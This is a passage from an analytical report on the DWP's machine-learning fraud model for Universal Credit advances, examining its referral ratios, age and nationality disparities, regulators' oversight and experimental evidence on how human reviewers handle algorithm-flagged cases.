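DWP's evidence that the model works is a single ratio. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether DWP collected data on errors and false positives from its fraud detection tools, the minister, Andrew Western, replied that the model performed "approximately three times better than a control group", according to the UK Parliament record. This does not answer the question, and the ratio does not show how many of the people flagged were cleared. The model would be about three times as effective whether reviewers refused 6% of high-risk referrals and 2% of a random sample, or 60% and 20%, but 94% of the people it flagged would be cleared in the first case and 40% in the second.

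If high-risk requests make up a share s of the comparison sample after any weighting, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ s. The result of 2.9 therefore means that their share was at most about 34%. This rules out an unweighted sample that was half high-risk, for which the ratio would be at most 2. Most likely, the sample as DWP uses it resembles all the requests that the model scores.

On that reading, the published ratios can be used to work out a maximum referral rate, which DWP does not state. The model cannot refer more than 100% of any group, so if it was 49.24 times as likely to refer a request from someone aged 66 or over as one from someone aged 35 to 44, it referred at most 2.03% of the younger group's requests. Combined with the other ratios, this means it referred at most 3.4% of requests from people aged 16 to 24 and 5.7% from those aged 55 to 65. Since the 35 to 44 group made the most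 requests, the overall rate cannot have been above about 4%, whatever the sizes of the other groups.

If the model refers 4% of requests, and these are 2.9 times as likely as average to end in a refusal, they include 11.6% of all the requests that reviewers would refuse if they checked everyone. The model would let through the other 88%, although other fraud controls may stop some of those. DWP is right that the model does better than picking requests at random, but the improvement, though real, is modest for a tool that flags non-UK nationals at more than twice the rate of UK nationals.

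The ratio also implies that reviewers refuse low-risk requests about a third as often as high-risk ones. Some of the low-risk people they refuse may be honest. If reviewers refused a few per cent of honest requests regardless of the model's risk rating, both refusal rates would rise by a similar amount and the ratio would fall. Careless reviewing could therefore make the model look less effective than it is, while biased refusals of people in the flagged groups could make it look better.

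### How many people reviewers cleared

Schofield told MPs that reviewers had refused around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, but not how many they had approved. Each possible refusal rate implies a different number of approvals. The last column shows the share that reviewers would refuse in a random sample of all scored requests, given the ratio of 2.9.

| Assumed refusal rate for high-risk referrals | Referred in three years | Cleared in three years | Cleared per year | Implied refusal rate in a random sample |
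|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 117,000 | 110,000 | 37,000 | 2.1% |
| 10% | 70,000 | 63,000 | 21,000 | 3.4% |
| 20% | 35,000 | 28,000 | 9,300 | 6.9% |
| 30% | 23,000 | 16,000 | 5,400 | 10.3% |

The refusal rate for high-risk requests is unlikely to be much below 6%. If the model scores almost a million requests a year, as Big Brother Watch says, and refers no more than 4% of them, reviewers receive at most about 40,000 high-risk requests a year. They refuse about 2,300, which is about 6% of 40,000.

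The upper end is less certain. DWP estimated that fraud and error in advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25, out of £0.8 billion paid, or at most about 7.5% of the money. If reviewers refused only requests that were fraudulent or wrong, they would refuse at most about 7.5% of a random sample, and 2.9 times that is about 22%. A 30% refusal rate would mean reviewers refuse more requests than DWP's highest estimate of fraud and error can explain. This test is rough because the estimate is a share of money instead of requests and leaves out fraud that DWP stopped before payment.

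Refusal rates between 6% and 22% would mean that reviewers cleared between 8,000 and 37,000 high-risk requests a year, or roughly 4 to 16 for each one they refused. These figures count requests rather than people, since someone can ask more than once, and they exclude the control cases that reviewers checked and approved. The range also suggests that the 10% column in the earlier table is closer to the truth than the 30% column, and that couples are probably checked and cleared about as often as single people, or slightly less often.

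Schofield's figure for the money saved, less than £5 million, has the same flaw as the count of correct referrals. It works out at less than about £710 for each of the 7,000 refusals, not far above the average advance of £570, so DWP seems to have counted the full amount of every loan it refused. Honest claimants would have repaid their advances, so refusing them saved nothing but still added several hundred pounds each to the total. Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*, which summarises a National Audit Office report, gives a similar estimate of £4.4 million saved since May 2022.

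Even at face value, the model's direct saving of no more than about £1.7 million a year is small next to the losses DWP is trying to prevent. DWP says in the fairness assessment that the model "contributed to more than halving" the estimated scale of advances fraud. Schofield put the fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024-25, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The two ranges overlap so much that it is hard to say how far fraud fell. When Trendall asked whether the savings had covered the tool's cost, DWP did not say.

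All these estimates are less certain because DWP does not run random checks to measure fraud. Its reviewers do decide a random sample of low-risk requests. If DWP trusted those decisions as a measure of fraud, it could combine them with the decisions on high-risk requests and publish an estimate. Caution about doing so is reasonable, because a short review before payment is not a full investigation. But the same caution should apply to the 2.9 ratio and every figure for correct referrals, which come from the same kind of decision.

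### Results since the promise to retrain

DWP promised in July 2025 to retrain the model and then repeat the fairness analysis to see whether the gaps by age and nationality had narrowed. Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. The permanent secretary wrote to MPs about that assessment on 10 July 2026, and the Public Accounts Committee published the letter on 3 September (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The committee's listing gives the letter's subject and date but no results.

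Other official statements from the same months contain no new figures by group. When the IMA closed its case in August 2026, it still cited the July 2025 fairness assessment. In October the minister did not provide the referral and outcome rates that Ben Spencer had asked for, although repeating the analysis would have produced them at least for age.

If retraining has worked for older claimants, the referral ratio for ages 55 to 65 should have fallen well below 2.80 and the correct-referral ratio risen from 0.58 towards 1. For non-UK nationals, the correct-referral ratio was already close to 1, so only a fall in their referral ratio from 2.27 would show that the gap had narrowed. An improvement on 2.9 would not show this, because the model could get better at finding requests that reviewers refuse while still referring non-UK nationals more than twice as often.

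## What auditors, regulators and campaigners were able to check

DWP's figures can't show whether its reviewers are right, because DWP judges the model by what the reviewers decide. An outsider with access to the cases might be able to check. A regulator, an auditor, a campaign group and a watchdog for EU citizens have each looked at how DWP uses algorithms against fraud. None found that an algorithm refuses claimants. But most of what they know about human review comes from DWP's descriptions, and none has reported testing whether reviewers make the right decisions.

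### The Information Commissioner's inquiry

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, held an inquiry after hearing concerns about algorithms in the welfare system. It consulted technology suppliers, 11 local authorities and DWP. In January 2023, Bonner, a deputy commissioner, wrote in *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities* (Bonner, 2023) that the ICO had found no evidence that algorithms harmed claimants or cost them money. He added that, as the ICO understood it, there was "meaningful human involvement before any final decision is made on benefit entitlement".

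Like Maynard's assurance to Parliament, this covers only decisions on entitlement, so it leaves out refused advances and suspensions. The inquiry was also mainly about councils, and many suppliers said their products did not use machine learning, only a simple algorithm to reduce paperwork. Evidence about such tools is of little use for judging a classifier that picks out possible fraudsters.

DWP described the result more strongly in its 2022-23 accounts, writing that the ICO had found "sufficient and meaningful human involvement in the processes examined". Someone then asked the ICO, through a freedom of information request, whether it had investigated DWP's own systems. The Information Commissioner's Office (2023) replied in August that the inquiry had considered "any relevant systems" used by DWP. The ICO withheld its closing letter to DWP and some of its findings, partly because DWP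 and others had given it information in confidence.

With the reply, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) released parts of its internal *Inquiry Closure Record*. They show that the inquiry team questioned the suppliers first, used the answers to draft questions for councils, and reviewed each response. While questioning DWP, the team also asked the ICO's technology policy staff for advice. It considered the ICO's regulatory powers unnecessary and never used them. The released parts contain no mention of a visit, a case file or an interview with a reviewer. On the public record, then, the ICO based its view of human involvement on what the organisations told it.

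The ICO does not name the Advances model in those parts either. DWP had been using the model since May 2022, eight months before Bonner's post, so "any relevant systems" probably included it. The ICO has not confirmed this.

The inquiry team also wrote that it had found no evidence to support concerns about discrimination and bias, but DWP may already have had some. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of freedom of information requests, reports that DWP had tested the Advances model for fairness before launch. It also quotes a July 2023 National Audit Office finding of "some evidence of bias" towards older claimants in some of DWP's models. It is unclear whether DWP showed the ICO any of this.

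### What the legal test covers

The ICO's phrase comes from the legal test for automated decisions, which DWP said in its impact assessment the model did not make. A decision with a significant effect passes the test only if a person was meaningfully involved in making it, and having an employee somewhere in the process is not enough. When the ICO later spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software, it concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, often without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

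On paper, DWP's reviewers easily pass the test because they can approve or refuse a claim, have its details, and have no score to copy. Whether they pass in practice depends on how they handle each case, which the ICO does not report having examined.

Even a clear pass would not show whether referrals are unequal, because the test applies to the decision and not to how DWP chose the case.

### What the auditors read and what they watched

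In its July 2023 report on DWP's accounts, the National Audit Office (NAO) warned that machine learning could select too many people from groups with protected characteristics, because of either the model's design or the data. UKAuthority reported that the NAO acknowledged DWP had tight governance and controls. The NAO also found that DWP had a limited ability to test for unfair effects, partly because claimants skipped the equality questions and partly because DWP kept personal data separate on its analytical platforms.

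Currie and Spring quote the NAO as saying that some bias towards older claimants was to be expected, because fraudsters are more likely to claim to be over 25 to get a higher payment. This may explain why a model would flag people who say they are 26, but not why the Advances model refers people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, since a fraudster gets the same higher rate by claiming to be 40 as by claiming to be 60.

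The National Audit Office's fullest account of the model is *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, published in October 2025. The NAO described people aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals as "over-referred", a blunter term than any DWP had used. It also noted that referred claimants must find and provide more evidence, so the burden falls more heavily on these groups. It reported that DWP had no estimate of the cost of developing and running the model, because it could not separate this from its other spending on data analytics.

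DWP had left it unclear whether the model learns from reviewers' decisions. The NAO states that DWP feeds review outcomes back into the algorithm to make it more effective. Wrongful refusals can therefore influence later referrals, although the NAO concluded only that DWP must keep updating its fairness assessment.

For this study the auditors interviewed DWP officials and four outside organisations, including Citizens Advice and the Child Poverty Action Group. They read unpublished documents on the fairness of the Advances model and of four others that DWP was developing. They also visited two DWP sites in Newcastle, one that handled Pension Credit claims and one where they watched Targeted Case Review agents at work and talked to front-line staff.

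The NAO lists no visit to the people who review advances. It gives its own observation as a source for its chart of Targeted Case Review, but only DWP's documentation for its chart of the Advances model. The Advances chart includes the main safeguards that DWP claims: hidden scores, control-group referrals and a human decision. The NAO confirmed that these were DWP's documented procedures, but did not report checking whether reviewers followed them or whether the safeguards worked.

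The National Audit Office (NAO) does not discuss machine learning in its annual audit reports, *Report on Accounts* (2025) and *Report on Accounts* (2026). In the 2026 report, the NAO says that it has begun to use Universal Credit as a test case for assessing DWP's controls against fraud and error. DWP has supplied a written assessment of those controls, and the two organisations are holding workshops on the areas where DWP loses most money. The NAO wants to know how far DWP could reduce its losses at a reasonable cost. This work could eventually cover the checks on advances, but it is not designed to find out whether those checks are fair.

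### What campaigners could find out

Foxglove, a group that campaigns against unfair algorithms, began investigating DWP in 2021 with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. They planned a legal challenge to an algorithm that seemed to single out disabled people as fraudsters. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* sets out what they had learned after three years: caseworkers do not see the risk score, they receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases, and a person reviews every case. Foxglove had not been able to prove that the algorithm made any decisions, and the case ended.

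Foxglove does not name the system, but it was probably describing the Advances model loosely. The hidden scores and the mix of cases match DWP's description of that model, and in October 2025 the NAO counted only one machine-learning model in use. However, Foxglove could have been describing a different tool. It describes an algorithm that scores each person claiming a benefit and sends every case to a caseworker, whereas the Advances model scores loan requests, most of which the system approves without review. The investigation also started before the model went live.

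Foxglove concluded that the algorithm "does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review". This claim goes further than its evidence, because the algorithm still influences who has a review. Foxglove had better support for its statement that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm's decisions were not causing disabled people to be unfairly targeted. If the system was the Advances model, DWP's later figures also support that statement, because the model refers people who have reported an illness much less often than others.

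Other campaigners and members of the public have relied on freedom of information law. Currie and Spring analysed 51 requests to DWP about its fraud detection tools, made from 2018 onwards. DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part. In four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the ICO, and others who asked for the same information but did not complain got nothing.

In its replies, DWP confirmed that it sends caseworkers control cases without identifying them as controls. It refused to release the accuracy and error rates of its analytical tools, or the training manuals for staff who work with its intelligence service. Outsiders could therefore learn how DWP designed the review but not how well it worked.

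Pressure from Parliament achieved more. Public Law Project told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP was extending its models without having concluded that they were fair. DWP admitted that its first algorithm "did not work very well at first", but declined to give more detail on how it would prevent unfair effects. In January 2025 the committee asked DWP to share the results of its 2024 fairness analysis. MPs received a private briefing that June, and DWP published its new assessment in July.

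The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also rules on freedom of information complaints. In September 2025 it decided that DWP could not withhold details of its AI tools on the grounds that it intended to publish them later (*Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2025). DWP's transparency record for the Advances model appeared that December. But in April 2026 the ICO allowed DWP to refuse another request about its algorithms because answering would cost too much (*Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2026).

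### An assurance about nationality

The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, had better access than the campaigners. It had heard concerns that DWP's use of machine learning might discriminate against some nationalities. Its staff met DWP officials, visited a site and discussed classified information that the IMA cannot publish. In August 2026 it decided to take no further action because it was satisfied that DWP had effective safeguards and that the EU and European Free Trade Association citizens it protects were at no greater risk of disadvantage from the model.

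The IMA's public summary gives one specific reason, DWP's assurance that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. Even if this is true, the model could still refer non-UK nationals far more often. Suppose a hypothetical model used only whether a claimant's bank account is new, and referred 15% of people with a new account and 1% of everyone else. It would refer new arrivals to the UK more often, because they are more likely to have opened an account recently.

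| | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| With a new bank account | 500 | 2,000 |
| Referred because of a new account (15%) | 75 | 300 |
| Referred from everyone else (1%) | 95 | 80 |
| Total referred | 170 (1.7%) | 380 (3.8%) |

The illustrative model treats people with new accounts the same, whatever their nationality. It still refers non-UK nationals 2.2 times as often as UK nationals, close to the 2.27 times that DWP found for the real model. The phrase "or similar" may rule out obvious substitutes for nationality, such as country of birth, but it hardly rules out every ordinary detail that differs between the groups.

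Using a protected characteristic does not automatically make a model unfair. According to the NAO, age is the only one the Advances model uses, and DWP includes it because age can affect the size of the advance. Fairness depends on how often the model refers each group, whatever its inputs.

The IMA may still be right about the people it protects. DWP's figure combines all non-UK nationals, so the gap could be smaller for EU citizens than for others. The classified material may show this, or the IMA may count only a refused advance as a disadvantage. The IMA does not say which applies, and it does not mention the 2.27 figure, although it discussed the fairness assessment with DWP.

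The IMA also drew on assurances from other bodies, but these add less than they appear to. DWP pointed it to an ICO report, whose published finding was about decisions on entitlement, and to an NAO accounts report that assessed the model. The 2025 and 2026 accounts reports do not cover machine learning, so the IMA must have meant either an older one or the October 2025 study, in which the NAO described non-UK nationals as over-referred. Both the ICO and the NAO had relied heavily on information from DWP.

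### Nobody has reported re-deciding a sample

None of the four bodies reports having watched a reviewer decide an advance request. The NAO came closest, by observing Targeted Case Review, a different kind of check done by different staff. The IMA went on site and describes receiving data and information there, but it does not describe observing reviews. It may have seen more than it can disclose, because some of that material is classified.

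None of them reports re-deciding a sample of decided requests, either. The NAO has done something similar elsewhere in DWP. For the 2024-25 accounts, its auditors tested a sample of underpayments to see whether DWP had correctly attributed them to the claimant's mistake or its own. They disagreed with DWP in some cases, but not enough to change the totals materially. DWP staff had already classified these cases for official statistics, and no payment depended on the result.

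A similar test of advances would need only a fraction of the about 7,000 high-risk requests that reviewers have refused. Independent assessors could re-examine 400 refusals of UK nationals and 400 of non-UK nationals, without knowing the original decision. If they found that 10% of the refusals of UK nationals and 17% of those of non-UK nationals were wrong, that gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. They would also have to re-examine some approvals to find the fraud that reviewers let through.

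The assessors could be wrong too, especially if the file holds only what the first reviewer wrote down. But even just counting how often two people disagree about the same request would give evidence about the reviewers without assuming their first decision was correct.

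## What experiments show about people who judge cases picked by an algorithm

No outside body has reported testing whether DWP's reviewers decide correctly, so the closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judge cases with an algorithm's advice. In most of them, people follow the advice only some of the time, and they often ignore it when it is right. But they are bad at recognising which advice is wrong or biased, and DWP relies on its reviewers to correct the model's mistakes. The main difficulty in applying this evidence to DWP is that nearly all the participants saw a score or a recommendation, and DWP's reviewers see neither.

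### Ways of misjudging a flagged case

Automation bias takes two forms. Someone may act on a machine's wrong output despite evidence against it, for example by refusing an honest request because it has a high fraud score. Or they may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The second form has little opportunity to occur with the Advances model, because reviewers do not know which cases are low-risk controls and so have no reason to check them less carefully, and nobody reviews the requests that the system approves automatically.

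Selective adherence means following an algorithm's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For example, an official might accept a fraud warning about a foreign claimant but question the same warning about a British one. Anchoring means that people who start from a figure, such as a risk score, tend to adjust too little away from it. Some people instead reject good advice because a machine gave it, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

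People who search for something rare miss a larger share of it than people who find it often, even when they get no advice. Researchers know this low-prevalence effect mainly from visual searches, such as checking X-ray images of baggage for weapons. A reviewer who approves almost every request might similarly stop noticing the few fraudulent ones.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Few people followed an algorithm's incorrect advice in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). The figure was 9.0% among 1,592 members of the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but their training did not seem to make them more willing to take good advice. The study counted every failure to follow correct advice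 as algorithm aversion, so its total for aversion includes people who simply disagreed with the advice.

If DWP's reviewers behaved like this with fraud warnings, the more common error would be to approve fraudulent requests, which costs DWP money but does not hurt honest claimants. Refusing honest people would be rarer but would still matter, because most of the people the model flags are probably honest. Suppose reviewers refuse 10% of high-risk referrals, or about 2,300 a year, and clear about 21,000. If everyone they cleared was honest, and they wrongly refused 4% of honest people, about 880 of the 2,300 refusals would be mistakes. The 4% comes from people who saw the advice, so this is not an estimate for DWP, but it shows that a low error rate can make more than a third of refusals wrong.

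Counting how often people follow wrong advice can also mislead, because some of them might have made the same mistake unaided. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) therefore compared people who had AI help with people who did not. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, here over a debt. Participants checked whether cases met legal requirements. Those with AI help were more accurate on six of the seven requirements reported and about as accurate on the seventh. On the hardest, the date of the last payment, accuracy was 88% with help and 78% without. But when the AI was wrong, people with its help tended to do slightly worse than those working alone. This is evidence of a mild automation bias, which was smaller than the overall benefit.

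*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, also describes the effect of algorithms' recommendations in laboratory studies as modest. In one experiment it covers, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

People may also follow advice because it matches what they already think. In *'Just like I thought'*, researchers gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. They could probably have corrected a faulty recommendation that seemed odd to them, but not one that matched their own mistaken hunch.

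This is a particular problem for DWP because its model learns from the outcomes of reviews. If reviewers are too suspicious of some ordinary feature of a claim, the model may learn to flag claims that have it, and the same reviewers are the least likely to see those flags as mistakes.

### Whether people correct biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked each of them to choose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers paid the professionals according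 to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to decide alone, with a "fair" AI or with a "generic" AI. The fair AI ignored gender and nationality, while the generic one used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less so. Participants were told which AI they had, and those with the generic one were warned that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

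The warning seems to have had little effect. Participants gave the generic AI's grades as much weight as the fair AI's. Those who decided alone favoured women, but those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Human oversight therefore failed to stop the AI's bias from affecting decisions, even though the overseers knew about it.

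EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission site, said people were "just as likely" to follow advice whether or not the AI was programmed to be fair. This is accurate but may suggest that people followed the advice more than they did. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. The biased AI still changed the outcome because many small effects in the same direction add up to a difference between groups, even if they change few individual decisions.

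The study offers less support for selective adherence. In their conclusion, Gaudeul and colleagues write that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But in their main test, participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none. If people had mainly used the advice to justify their prejudices, those prejudices should have influenced their choices more when they had advice. The AI added its own bias to the participants' biases, but neither seems to have amplified the other.

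HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. Their choices tended to mirror the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little besides the recommendation and signs of the candidates' race on which to base a choice. People with more information might have relied less on the advice. DWP reviewers see the whole claim, so they are probably more like the bankers and recruiters in the European study.

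Human review sometimes makes the result fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured the gender balance of candidates at different stages of recruitment, on a scale where a higher score is fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. After recruiters chose from them, the score was 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched by hand. Recruiters who saw the AI's list and then searched further scored higher still. In child protection, the randomised field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving staff a risk score halved disparities in harm to children.

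The recruiters did best when they could look beyond the AI's list, which DWP reviewers cannot do. If the model refers too many non-UK nationals, reviewers can clear them one at a time but cannot replace them with people the model left out. The first improvement, from 0.699 to 0.791, is the relevant one for DWP because it came from people choosing among cases an algorithm had already selected. It shows that people can undo some of a bias, but not that they will undo all of it or that DWP's reviewers undo any.

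### How a risk score changes judgements

People who see an accurate score tend to become more accurate, but they are often still less accurate than the score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people online to estimate the chance that criminal defendants would be arrested or miss court if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants from short profiles that included race and gender. Some also saw a risk score, built to resemble those used in US courts, that did not use race or gender.

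For each defendant, the researchers measured how far the score moved people's estimates. For example, if people who didn't see the score gave an average of 30%, the score was 50%, and people who saw it gave an average of 42%, the score had moved them 12 of the 20 points, an influence of 0.6. The actual average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement. The false alarm rate was 14.8% among people who saw the score and 17.7% among those who didn't. The score alone would have had a rate of 10.1%.

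When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence on them was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it was lower, its influence did not differ by race. Participants also set their estimates above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones. This second gap seems to have come from other details in the profiles, because race had no significant link to it after controlling for factors such as prior arrests and convictions. The score already reflected the defendant's criminal record, but participants saw the record too and raised their estimates again because of it.

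Participants in Green and Chen's experiments could not tell when the score was less accurate or less fair in the cases they saw, and those who were more confident in their predictions did slightly worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of the research, similarly concludes that people's judgements about when to depart from an algorithm are usually wrong. It is not fully independent, because some of the evidence it cites is Green and Chen's. Their participants were ordinary internet users who had spent about 20 minutes on the task, and DWP's reviewers should know far more about benefit claims.

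A second experiment is closer to what DWP does because it involved loans from public funds. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked whether a score changes only how risky people think an applicant is, or also how much risk they will accept. An official who rejects more applicants after seeing a score may have learned that they are riskier than they looked, but may also have started to care more about avoiding losses and less about helping people who need the money.

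To separate the score's effect on risk estimates from its effect on decisions, the researchers had some participants estimate the risk of default and others decide whether to approve the loan, with and without a score. They could then compare decisions about applicants who seemed equally risky. Participants who saw the score were more likely to reject an applicant at every level of perceived risk. In simulated decisions on thousands of cases, this greater caution cut the aid given by 8.3%, compared with what would have happened if the score had changed only the estimates of risk.

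The participants were again online volunteers, not officials, and 1,100 of the 2,140 worked on the loans. These were for home improvements, and the risk was default, not fraud. Still, an advance is also a loan of public money to people who are short of money, and refusing too many of them does harm that a fraud score does not measure. If receiving a "possible fraud" case makes a DWP reviewer more cautious, they may refuse some honest people without misjudging the facts. The experiment cannot show whether a referral without a score has this effect, because everyone who received a warning saw a number.

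### What hiding the score leaves

If blinding works as DWP describes, reviewers cannot anchor on the score, follow it against the evidence, or accept it for some groups and doubt it for others. These protections mean that the effect sizes from the experiments above should not be applied to DWP. But reviewers can still be influenced in ways that do not depend on seeing the score.

| Influence on the reviewer | Does it need a visible score? | What could still happen at DWP |
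|---|---|---|
| Acting on wrong advice | Yes | Little, if the score stays hidden |
| Anchoring | Yes | Little, if the score stays hidden |
| Selective adherence | Yes, or other visible advice | Stereotypes can still affect how a reviewer reads the claim |
| Suspicion of referred cases | No | Reviewers may expect to find fraud |
| Low-prevalence effect | No | Reviewers may miss rare frauds |
| Counting a detail twice | No | A detail that led to the referral may also count against the claimant in the review |

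The last of these could affect even a careful reviewer. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 requests are fraudulent, and that half of the fraudulent requests but only a tenth of the honest ones use a new bank account. A model that refers every request with a new account sends reviewers 1,080 requests, of which 100, or about 9%, are fraudulent. Every request in this queue has a new account, so the account no longer helps to tell fraudulent requests from honest ones. But a reviewer might know from experience that about one in eleven requests in the queue is fraudulent, and also know that new accounts are five times as common in fraudulent requests as in honest ones. If they raise their estimate to about 34% when they see a new account, they count the account twice, because it was already the reason for the referral.

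The participants who rated defendants as riskier for a criminal record that the score already included made much the same mistake. If non-UK nationals are more likely to have new accounts, as in the earlier hypothetical model, they would be flagged more often and then reviewed with more suspicion, even if no one considered their nationality. Control cases make this less likely because reviewers also see requests with older accounts, so a new account is again informative about risk.

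The low-prevalence effect could instead make reviewers who find little fraud quicker to approve requests. DWP's published figures suggest that reviewers refuse between 6% and 22% of high-risk requests, and the control cases should lower the overall refusal rate further. Adding control cases could therefore protect honest people from wrongful refusals but let more fraud through. DWP does not say whether the controls change how carefully reviewers check cases.

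It is hard to guess which of these pressures is stronger. Deciding whether a claim is honest differs from spotting a weapon in an X-ray, and reviewers may not learn whether they were right. Their expectations about how common fraud is could come from their own past refusals, from colleagues or from being told that their job is to stop fraud. A reviewer who wrongly refuses an honest claim may count it as fraud and so overestimate how common fraud is.

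Blinding also does not remove stereotypes, because reviewers can still see the claimant's details. The professionals in the European study favoured some groups even when they had no AI to advise them. That study was about hiring and lending, so it does not show whether DWP's staff share those preferences. DWP could find out by comparing decisions on similar requests with and without details that suggest nationality or age.

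### An experiment on DWP's own reviewers

DWP could settle much of this by having its reviewers decide the same requests in two queues. One queue would contain mostly high-risk referrals, with a small share of controls. The other would resemble all the requests that the model scores, so about 4% or less would be high-risk. The researchers would put copies of the test requests into both queues, and different reviewers would decide them without knowing which queue they were in or which requests were part of the test. To avoid harming anyone, DWP could use requests that it has already decided.

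Reviewers would need to work in their queue for a few weeks before the test requests arrived, so that they could form an expectation of how much fraud it contained. If reviewers in different queues then consistently decided identical requests differently, the queue would be the cause. Unlike DWP's present figures, this test would not depend on assuming that any refusal was correct.

Suppose reviewers refuse 5% of the test requests only when they appear in the high-risk queue and 3% only when they appear in the ordinary one. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference, DWP would need about 1,600 test requests, or 3,200 decisions. It would need more if each reviewer decided many of them, because one unusually strict person could then distort the result. To detect whether the queue affects non-UK nationals more than UK nationals by a similar amount, it would need about 6,400 requests,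 split equally between the two groups.

A difference between the queues would not show which one produced better decisions, because the stricter reviewers might have caught real fraud that the others missed. To find out, investigators who do not know either decision could examine the requests on which the queues disagreed, about 130 of the 1,600 (8%) in this example. If most of the people refused only in the high-risk queue turned out to be honest, the referral itself would be causing wrongful refusals. If most were fraudulent, the greater suspicion would be helping reviewers catch fraud that the ordinary queue missed.

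DWP could add two further comparisons:

- Some reviewers could see the model's score. The difference between their decisions and those of reviewers who cannot see it would show how much protection blinding gives.
- Some copies could leave out the claimant's name, nationality and date of birth, where the reviewer does not need them to check the claim. If this changed the refusal rate for non-UK nationals more than for UK nationals, the reviewers' own assumptions would probably be part of the reason.

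Reviewers might be more careful if they knew about the test. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. It also cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely more on a machine. The test should therefore use normal workloads and targets, and mix the test requests in with ordinary work, so that it measures the review claimants usually get rather than the best that DWP's staff can do.

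## What happened when staff reviewed flags in other welfare systems

In most of the experiments, no real family was affected when a participant got a case wrong. Four public authorities offer evidence from live cases: a child protection agency in Pennsylvania, the Dutch tax authority, the city of Amsterdam, and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax office. They differed in what staff knew about the flag, whether the authority acted against a family before or after staff looked at the case, and whether review made treatment more equal across groups.

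### Allegheny County's risk scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, must by law investigate reports of child abuse, but staff called screeners decide whether to investigate most reports of child neglect. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to predict risks such as a child's removal from home and gives each report a score from 1 to 20.

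According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), screeners gather information and recommend what to do before they run the scoring tool. They then pass the report to a supervisor, who decides. The highest scores carry a "mandatory" label, which supervisors can override if they document why, and they did so for 21% of the children with that label. Staff see a score but no reasons for it, and the family hears nothing until someone decides to investigate.

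For about the first year and a half, a fault gave the tool some wrong data, often a zero instead of a count, so some of the scores it showed were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared staff decisions with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators, who do not see the score, later opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15% in the second, so the screeners were often right to be suspicious. For scores that were too high, the researchers found a clear difference only in the highest band. This result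 is less encouraging for DWP, because an honest claimant whom the Advances model flags has, in effect, a score that is too high.

The study has other limits. The corrected score is still only a prediction, and most of the errors were small. Nobody knows what staff would have decided about the mislabelled cases if they had seen no label. The researchers also point out that screeners could look up the correct records themselves and had learned the job before the tool existed. Screeners trained on the tool from the start might do worse.

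### The racial gap in Allegheny

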